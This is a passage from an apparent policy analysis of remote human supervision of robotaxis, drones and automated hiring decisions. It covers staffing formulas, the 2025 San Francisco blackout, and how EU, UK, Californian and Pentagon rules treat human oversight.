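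Even as a measure of answering capacity, 43 cars per agent is approximate. Some of the 3,000 cars will be charging or parked, so each agent covers fewer than 43 active cars. But the 70 agents are not interchangeable. They include a specialist team that deals with crashes and the police, and agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for. The figure is also dated. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet, which by then had 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With 70 agents that would be 64 cars each, but the number of agents has probably changed too.

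### The workload formula

For machines that call for help, a better starting point is the amount of work they create:

**People kept busy = machines × requests per machine per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600**

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The table applies the formula to an ordinary hour for a fleet of Waymo's size and to a bad hour in one city.

| | Ordinary hour, whole fleet | Bad hour, one city |
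|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,000 | 800 |
| Requests per car per hour (assumed) | 1 | 6 |
| Seconds per request (assumed) | 30 | 60 |
| People kept busy | 25 | 80 |

In the ordinary hour, 70 agents would be busy for a little over a third of their time. In the bad hour, one city would need 80 people, more than Waymo had on duty for its entire fleet, and the other 2,200 cars would still need about 18 more.

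The request rates are assumptions because all seven companies refused to disclose theirs, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the information a trade secret. A footnote in the office's original letter mentions an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and old, and the footnote doesn't give the number of cars involved.

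Outsiders can at least calculate an upper limit on the number of requests agents answer per ride. If 70 agents handled 30-second requests without a pause, they would answer 8,400 an hour, or about 1.4 million a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so its agents could not have answered more than about 3.5 requests per ride on average. The actual number is probably much lower, because agents take breaks and some requests take far longer than 30 seconds.

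Anyone who uses the formula with a company's real data should check three of the inputs.

- Requests. Those that a car resolves before an agent answers should count only if an agent had already started work on them.
- Time. The clock should start when the agent opens the request and stop when they are free for another. Averages need care here, because a crash that occupies someone for an hour takes as much time as 120 ordinary requests.
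- Staff. "On duty" may include people on a break. May Mobility's agents are at work for eight and a quarter hours and have 80 minutes of breaks, about a sixth of the shift. A company with that schedule would need 30 people on shift to keep 25 at their screens.

The inputs also change as the software improves. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6% now. A staffing level based on the 2022 requests would be of little use today. Better software does not always reduce the work, though, because a company may use it to enter a city that is harder to drive in.

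### Fan-out and its limits

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to calculate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

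**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

In the ordinary hour above, a car works alone for 59.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, so the fan-out is 120. In the bad hour, it works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, so the fan-out falls to 10, even though the cars and staff are the same. Waymo's 43 cars per agent would be well within the limit in the ordinary hour but more than four times the limit in the bad one.

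The basic calculation overestimates how many robots one person can supervise because it assumes that no two will need attention at the same time. When two do, one must wait. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, and her colleagues later added waiting time to the formula. This includes the time a person needs to understand what a robot is doing when they have not been watching it.

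Fan-out also does not measure mistakes. A person might keep up with 120 cars by giving quick answers that are often wrong. Experiments are better at showing when this starts to happen. In one that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to new targets. Their performance and their awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance declines once someone is busy more than about 70% of the time.

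In the examples above, that threshold would raise the number of people needed from 25 to 36 in the ordinary hour, and from 80 to about 115 in the bad one. The threshold is only a rough guide for road vehicles, because a robotaxi, unlike a missile, can usually stop and wait for an answer.

A company that offers its own experiment as evidence for a ratio should report wrong answers as well as response times, and should test its ordinary staff near the end of a shift. Most importantly, it should report how the requests arrived, because requests at regular intervals are the easiest case.

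### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed and waits for an answer. In the terms used earlier, the assistant is in the loop for that decision.

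Waymo gave its first account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo refused to tell state regulators how many of its cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside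 help.

That is nearly two stops per car. Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026) mistakenly report the number of stops as the number of cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, 62 by Waymo's count.

Waymo points out that not every stop involved a dark signal. Some cars were stuck in congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so not all 1,593 stops should be counted as late answers from remote assistants. But even at the minimum of two minutes each, the stops add up to 53 hours.

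*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and draws on fire, police and emergency dispatch records. Mass Transit (2026) adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. The table combines these with Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
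| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, which delays it by 40 minutes |
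| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a fire engine blocked on the same street |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless cars causing problems than at any other time that day |

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and SFMTA believes the dispatchers were on hold for most of that time. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

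SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low because its staff had more urgent things to do than record incidents. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the city has records of at least four.

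Six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

### What Waymo has changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff, a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and better staffing during major incidents.

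Waymo would not say how many staff it had added for surges. According to SFCTA, it also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, or a date by which it would have more capacity. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase remote assistance to match. That assurance is hard to judge without numbers, especially since the company already forecast demand by city and time of day.

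The software changes should help most in another power cut. They will help less if a different problem prompts questions from many cars at once, such as an earthquake that closes streets all over the city. Fewer questions are an improvement only if the cars make the right decisions on their own. Police officers often direct traffic by hand in a blackout, and Rivers reported that one of the November 2026 recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

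### Why simultaneous requests defeat an average

A large shared pool of agents works very well on an ordinary day. A fallen branch in front of a car in Phoenix doesn't affect whether a car in Austin meets a badly parked lorry. If requests are independent in this way, the number of busy agents stays fairly close to its average. With an average of 25, it would rarely go above 40, so 70 agents would look like a generous reserve.

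Requests for help are no longer independent during a blackout, because hundreds of cars need help with the same question at the same time. The size of the reserve on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how well the pool of supervisors will cope.

The effect on waiting times can be large. In the bad hour, about 18 of the 70 agents are busy with cars elsewhere, which leaves 52 for the city. Each request takes a minute, so they can answer 52 a minute. With 800 cars taking turns, each car gets an answer about every 15.4 minutes. It drives for nine of those minutes, gets help for one and waits for the other 5.4. At any moment, about 280 cars would be stopped in the street waiting for help. That is ten times the shortage of agents, since the company needs 98 and has 70.

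This simple model leaves out several things that would make matters worse. Stationary cars cause congestion, which leads to more unusual situations and more requests. Dispatchers and passengers also call about these cars, and somebody has to answer. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Helping the car at the back of such a line achieves nothing until someone moves the one at the front, so a queue that treats every car separately can waste much of the agents' time.

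Suspending the service does not end the problem immediately either, because cars already on the road still have to get through dark junctions to park. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports after 5:55 p.m.

A company can respond to a surge by adding agents or by reducing the number of cars that need them. Adding agents takes time unless the extra agents are already at work, and in San Francisco less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Reducing the number of cars can be faster. Zoox told Markey in its letter that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are, and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. With 52 agents and the assumed request rate, a company could keep 520 cars running without a queue, but it would have to park the other 280 somewhere safe before they reached the dark junctions.

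### Three ways to regulate staffing

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported Cummings's view that the blackout shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill, according to his office. A regulator could set a fixed ratio of vehicles to remote staff, limit how long a request for help may wait, or approve each company's staffing plan.

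| Rule | What it measures | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Staff on duty compared with cars | Count trainees, people on breaks or staff who cannot handle the request |
| Response-time duty | How long a car or caller waits | Stop the clock when someone picks up, or report only an average |
| Approved staffing plan | How the company prepares for expected and unusual demand | Use optimistic assumptions, or let the plan go out of date |

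**A fixed ratio** is the easiest rule to check, but it can be wasteful. Under China's ratio of one person for every three cars, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. In the ordinary hour, 975 of them would have had nothing to do. In the bad hour, the ratio would have required 267 people for 800 cars, but there was only enough work for 80.

A looser ratio would cost less but could leave too few people when many cars need help at once. At one person for every 20 cars, the same city would have only 40 people. The rule also needs to define who counts toward the ratio, because otherwise a company could count the same staff in every city where it operates.

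**A response-time duty** measures something that directly affects people on the road, and lets a company hire fewer staff as its software improves. Whether it works depends on when the clock stops. California's 30-second limit for emergency calls, for example, covers only the time taken to answer. A better measure would run until the car has moved or the company has given the caller a definite plan.

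Averages and long reporting periods can hide the event that the rule is meant to prevent. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, they send about 2.2 million in a month. Even if each of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco had involved one late answer, late answers would be less than 0.1% of that total. A company could meet a monthly target of answering 99.9% of requests within two minutes and still have caused the blackout's traffic jams. The regulator should ask for response times from the worst hour in each city.

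Its definition should also cover the right stops. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's summary of the state's new reporting rules defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on after an assistant answers may not count. Most of the stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on, so the commission's two-minute measure would include many stops that the DMV's reports might leave out.

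A response-time duty can also create bad incentives. A company can meet it by having its cars request help less often, which is safe only if the cars can handle those situations correctly on their own. Staff may also rush their answers. The regulator therefore needs to check the accuracy of answers as well as their speed.

**An approved staffing plan** is the only one of these rules that requires a company to prepare for a surge. California already requires companies to describe how they decide on the number of assistants. SFMTA wants the state to also require emergency plans that suit the size of the fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies, test the plans in exercises with those agencies, and update the plans when the fleet or service area grows.

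A plan has the same weakness as the peak estimates in California's SB 1246. In both, the company supplies most of the assumptions. Confidentiality makes a plan's assumptions harder to challenge, because the city agencies that deal with stranded cars may never see the numbers. A plan can also become inadequate as the fleet grows. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026, so a plan that was adequate in February might not have been by November.

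The plan is still the best basis for a rule if the regulator chooses the emergency and the company has to show how it would cope. For a robotaxi service, a suitable test might be a power cut at rush hour that causes every car in the city to send several requests for help an hour. The company would have to use its recorded request rates and say at what point it would start taking cars off the road. Records of waiting times would then show whether the plan works. A fixed ratio would be useful mainly for a new company that does not have these records yet.

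## Testing a remote supervisor against AI rules that require human oversight

Some AI rules require a human as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for instance, will require developers to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. Other rules, including some in European data protection law and California's privacy regulations, apply only when no human takes part in a decision, so a company can avoid them by adding a human.

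A supervisor in name only does harm under two kinds of law. If a law requires human oversight, the company breaks it and the public loses that protection. Other laws apply only to decisions made without a human, so a regulator that accepts the nominal supervisor exempts the system, and the people affected may lose the right to an explanation or an appeal. Companies gain in both situations by exaggerating what their staff do, so the test each law uses for human involvement matters a great deal.

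Most of these rules concern decisions about people, so they are useful comparisons for operations (a) to (d) but mostly do not govern them. They do govern a fifth case, in which a large employer uses software to decide which job applicants to reject, and a reviewer at a desk must approve each decision before it takes effect. The reviewer approves 400 in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds without a break.

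### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes recruitment software, credit scoring and the AI safety components of some regulated products. The "provider", usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseers must be able to do.

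- Understand the system. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor the system for faults. A remote assistant who knows the control screen well may still not know which road signs the cameras tend to misread. Monitoring does not have to mean watching every case. The desk reviewer's employer could track rejection rates and investigate if the software suddenly turned down twice as many applicants from one town.
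- Stay alert to over-reliance. They must "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. This is the weakest duty, because a person can know all about automation bias and still approve whatever appears on the screen when there is no time to do anything else.
- Interpret the output. They must be able to read a result correctly, with whatever explanation tools are available. A score of 62 is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know whether it measures experience, predicted performance or similarity to past recruits.
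- Override it. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", in the text that activeMind.legal reproduces. A power to change next month's settings is therefore not enough.
- Stop it. They must be able to intervene, or to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For recruitment software this could mean holding all decisions until someone has checked them. For a pavement robot halfway across a road, stopping at once may be the wrong design.

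The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* lists ways a system can appear to meet these duties without actually meeting them. A screen may show an answer with no sign of uncertainty, or an explanation may assume knowledge that the overseer lacks. Using the override may require a manager's permission. The guide sensibly recommends extra steps before consequential actions, but a reviewer with a daily target will see each one as lost time unless the employer lowers the target.

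None of the five duties limits the number of cases per person. Article 14 ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could object to an impossible workload, but the article sets no maximum. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule doesn't limit how many matches each person reviews, and two people who each glanced at a match for five seconds would meet the two-person minimum.

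Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that people are "enabled" to oversee. A provider could do this very well, and the employer could still allow only 72 seconds per applicant. The employer's own duty is in Article 26(2), which requires a "deployer", the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define support, but excluding time would be odd, since training and authority are of little use to an overseer who cannot finish reading the file.

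*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments that test how well people oversee a system. Checklists take little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments take more effort and depend on the setting. For example, a checklist can confirm that a supervisor has a stop button, but not whether the supervisor would notice a reason to press it.

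### When Article 14 applies and what it leaves out

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products listed in section A of Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an employer that keeps its old software might not have to comply even after that date.

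The postponement makes little difference for motor vehicles and drones, which are in section B of Annex I. Article 2(2) of the Act applies only a few provisions to high-risk AI in section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. A robotaxi company therefore cannot breach Article 14 by assigning too many cars to one assistant. Its duties come from the vehicle approval rules and national road laws, and a drone company's duties come from aviation law.

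Article 14 could still affect these machines indirectly. The AI Act amended the EU's vehicle and aviation laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes certain new technical rules on AI safety components. A future vehicle approval rule might therefore contain its own version of the five duties. Until then, a company that cites Article 14 in a safety case for a car is using it as a voluntary benchmark.

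It is less certain whether Article 14 applies directly to delivery robots. The Act as adopted in 2024 put machinery in section A of the annex, which would have brought the AI safety components of some robots directly under Article 14. Lawmakers discussed moving machinery out of section A while negotiating the 2026 amendments, so a manufacturer should check the current consolidated annex before relying on either position.

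A robotaxi company may also unknowingly run a high-risk system to manage its staff. Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour or traits. Software that sends difficult requests to whichever remote assistants have answered fastest could qualify. Article 14 would then apply to that software, even though it would not apply to the car.

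### "Solely" automated decisions in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application would normally have such an effect. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Human involvement in making a decision can therefore take it outside Article 22, while human intervention after a solely automated decision serves as a safeguard.

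If "solely" is read literally, a single click by an employee would mean that the processing was no longer the only basis for the decision. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in their guidelines, which require meaningful oversight, "rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not set a maximum caseload, but considering all the data in 400 applications takes far more time than looking at 400 scores.

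The European Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave the bank a score predicting whether she would repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court that referred the case had found that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

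The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, because it did not refuse the loan, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

After the judgment, whether an employee was present at the last step matters less than what determined the outcome. An investigator can study this in one person's records across many cases. If the desk reviewer follows the software in 398 cases out of 400, that is some evidence that the software determines the outcome, though it isn't conclusive, because a careful reviewer would also follow good software most of the time. The cases in which the software was wrong are more informative, because a reviewer who approved those as quickly as the rest was probably not reviewing them.

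### The British and Californian tests

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal characteristics, such as someone's likely performance at work. If the software ranks applicants by predicted performance and the desk reviewer sees only the ranking, this factor weighs against finding the reviewer's involvement meaningful.

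The Act does not mention caseload or time, but the phrase "among other things" allows a regulator to consider both. A regulator could hardly judge whether human involvement was meaningful without asking how long it lasted. Ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to set a minimum standard of review, or to approve a quick check that would otherwise fail the test.

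California spells out the most. Its regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" cover tools that process personal information in order to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a tool substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a human to count as involved, the reviewer must do or have three things:

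1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with "any other information that is relevant";
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare. The California Privacy Protection Agency confirmed in its responses to public comments that the requirements apply only when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision. They therefore do not cover a robotaxi's ordinary driving manoeuvres.

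Earlier drafts also covered tools that merely "facilitate" a human decision. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns that, without this word, companies may escape the rules by claiming that humans monitor the decisions when they do so "in name only". The change did narrow the rules, but the final definition is better than the warning implies, because a person who only monitors does not review and analyse each output and so fails the second condition. The greater danger is in enforcement, because the business decides for itself whether its reviewers meet the conditions, and an applicant who never receives a notice about automated decisions has no reason to suspect that the reviewer did nothing.

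California's test sets no ratio either, but it applies to each decision separately. If the desk reviewer studies every tenth application properly and clicks through the others, the regulations would probably cover the 360 decisions that were clicked through but not the 40 that were reviewed carefully.

What happens when the human does not count also differs.

| Law | Test for the human | If the human does not count |
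|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | The decision is not based "solely" on automated processing | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, as amended | "Meaningful human involvement" | For most data the decision is lawful, but the person can demand an explanation, make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention |
| California | Knowledge, review and authority | The business must give notice and access to information, and normally offer a way to opt out |

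An EU employer therefore risks the most by relying on a nominal reviewer. A British employer can often admit that its process is fully automated and provide the safeguards instead, which may protect applicants better than a reviewer who has no time to read their applications.

### The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

By contrast, US military policy can class a weapon as autonomous even when a person supervises it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs the design, approval and use of such weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator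 watches and can override. A weapon is "semi-autonomous" if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with having a human on the loop. It also describes how one weapon can move between the two categories. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator still has to decide whether to strike, which puts the operator in the loop. On that account, the Altius is run as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it could act alone.

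The directive limits how far that choice can change the approval process. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip the special review by senior officials only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A weapon with an autonomous mode would still need the review even if nobody planned to use that mode this year. California's road rules have a similar effect, since a car with a capable automated system remains an "autonomous vehicle" even while a person drives it.

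Supervision can also exempt a weapon from that review, but mainly in defence. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and those that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The targets must always be objects such as missiles, not people. An operator has the least time to consider each target during a massed attack, so the exemption makes more sense as a judgement about the weapon's purpose and targets than as confidence that one person can check each incoming missile.

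The directive requires all weapons within its scope to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase or limit the number of weapons or targets per operator. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. An operator may also select a whole group of targets, so a single decision can cover many strikes. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade launches drones at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers tanks that the drones find one by one.

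CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike, as well as the drone or missile. The argument resembles the SCHUFA judgment. If an officer approves whatever the software recommends, the software in effect selects the target, and classifying the missile by who pressed the last button leaves that out.

The 2023 edition may have been replaced, or may be soon. A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. Anyone classifying a weapon can check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer text. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

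Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 memo on military AI "apparently removed" the policy's requirement for human judgement, but Just Security still described the requirement as Pentagon policy in July. Even if the memo weakened it, an operator-supervised weapon would still be autonomous, because the policy's definition of autonomy is separate from the requirement.

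### Operations (a) to (d) by analogy

The next table shows how these rules would apply to each operation if they covered it. The middle column shows whether a manoeuvre would count as a decision made without a human under the stricter Californian test.

| Operation | Could a person oversee it as Article 14 requires? | Made without a human? | On the Pentagon's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Remotely driven car | There is no automated driving to oversee | No | Not autonomous, unless the car also has a self-driving mode |
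| (b) Robotaxi that asks for advice | Yes for the requests; somebody else must watch for other faults | Yes, except when it waits for an answer | Autonomous, apart from the decisions it leaves to the assistant |
| (c) Watched drone fleet | They can stop it; whether they can monitor all twenty is doubtful | Yes | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| (d) Alternating pavement robot | Yes, while the connection lasts | Yes on the pavement, no at the crossing | A system with both kinds of mode |

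A remotely driven car is closely comparable to a munition that an operator guides by hand, which the Pentagon's directive does not cover. A car with a Level 4 system switched off would be treated differently because it has that mode, even though it isn't using it. The data protection tests would depend on who made each decision, regardless of the unused mode.

A desk reviewer approves a machine's answer, whereas a robotaxi's remote assistant supplies an answer that the machine acts on. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests looking for the step that determined the outcome, which in the Austin school bus incident was arguably the assistant's wrong answer. That would give the assistant Koopman's role of decider, even though the car did all the driving. The analogy is limited because the Court was protecting a loan applicant's rights and didn't consider who should be blamed for an accident.

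The agent would pass parts of California's test for that one question. They had the authority to answer either way, and their answer changed what the car did. Whether they could review all the relevant information depends on what the cameras showed and for how long. Nobody reviewed anything during the rest of the trip. A company that says its whole service has "a human in the loop" because assistants answer occasional questions is treating a few seconds of human involvement as if it covered the entire journey.

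Under EU aviation law, the fleet's twenty drones are not autonomous, because the person at the map can intervene. Under the Pentagon's definition, an armed fleet with the same controls would be autonomous even though the person could intervene, because the drones could choose and attack targets on their own. A manufacturer that sells to both markets shouldn't copy the word "autonomous" from one set of documents to the other.

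Being able to land a drone would also not satisfy the data protection tests. If the supervisor does nothing while a drone changes course, they may have considered the change and accepted it, or they may have been looking at another part of the map. The log would be the same in both cases. California requires review and analysis, so doing nothing would not count as involvement unless the company could show that the supervisor had looked at the change.

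The pavement robot makes its own decisions until the worker takes over at the crossing. If the connection drops halfway across, the worker loses both the override and the stop button, and whether the robot reaches the safe state required by Article 14 depends on its own programming.

### The reviewer with 72 seconds

The desk reviewer is in the loop in the most basic sense, because no decision takes effect without their approval. The recruitment system is therefore semi-autonomous, by analogy with the Pentagon's definition. That label is accurate, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the reviewer has considered any of the applications.

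| Rule | What it mainly turns on | The reviewer's position |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Presence | Passes with a click |
| GDPR guidelines | Authority, competence and information | Fails if there is no time to consider the relevant data |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the outcome depends on the software | At risk if the reviewer nearly always follows it |
| UK Act | "Meaningful" involvement, including the extent of profiling | Uncertain |
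| California | Authority and information; "review and analyse" implies time | Passes only for applications actually reviewed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Authority and information; "effectively" implies time | The software may pass even if the review is poor |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competence, authority and support | The employer may fail if support includes time |
| Pentagon definition | Whether the system can act without further human input | It cannot, so by analogy it is semi-autonomous |

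No rule in the table sets a minimum time, so whether 72 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to check. If the software rejects applicants for a driving job because they have no licence, a reviewer can check the licence field in ten seconds. If it rejects them for a low predicted performance score, the reviewer has to read a CV and a covering letter, work out what the score reflects and form an independent view. Few people could do that in 72 seconds, and even fewer could do it 400 times in a row.

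The average also doesn't show how the reviewer divides the day among applications. If the reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 20 difficult applications, only 44 seconds would remain for each of the others. The employer's records should therefore show how long the reviewer spent on each case and which documents they opened. A reviewer who approved a rejection without opening the CV did not meet California's second condition, even if the page was on the screen for a long time.

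Time pressure can also reduce a reviewer's authority. Suppose an approval takes 40 seconds but an override takes five minutes, because the reviewer must write a justification. To finish 400 cases in eight hours, the reviewer can override at most 49, or about 12%. If the software makes more mistakes than that, the reviewer must either miss the target or approve some decisions they know to be wrong, despite having full formal authority over every case. An investigator should ask how long an override takes, who sees the figures, and what happens to a reviewer who falls behind.

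The employer could meet these tests by hiring more reviewers or by letting the software make fewer decisions. It could also stop claiming that a human makes each decision and use the reviewer for appeals. California lets a business drop the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. If 20 of the 400 applicants appealed, the same reviewer would have 24 minutes for each. That is enough time to read an application properly, but an applicant who was wrongly rejected and did not appeal would stay rejected. In the EU, the employer could not switch to reviewing only appeals unless it first met one of the GDPR's exceptions.

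## Writing an oversight rule for one person and many machines

A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" would allow the desk reviewer with 72 seconds per application. To rule that out, a drafter has to specify the person's task, what they can see and control, and how long they have. The rule also has to cover many machines failing at once, a machine that gets no answer, and liability for mistakes. But because a weak supervisor can make a bad system look safe, the drafter first needs some reason to believe that supervision works.

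### The case against relying on a person

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in all three approaches. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, because they accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. The policies also legitimise faulty systems, since officials can answer complaints about the software by pointing to the person who checks it.

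One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

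Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm for important decisions. Private companies don't normally need public approval for their software, but a regulator could still ask them for evidence that their oversight works before issuing a permit.

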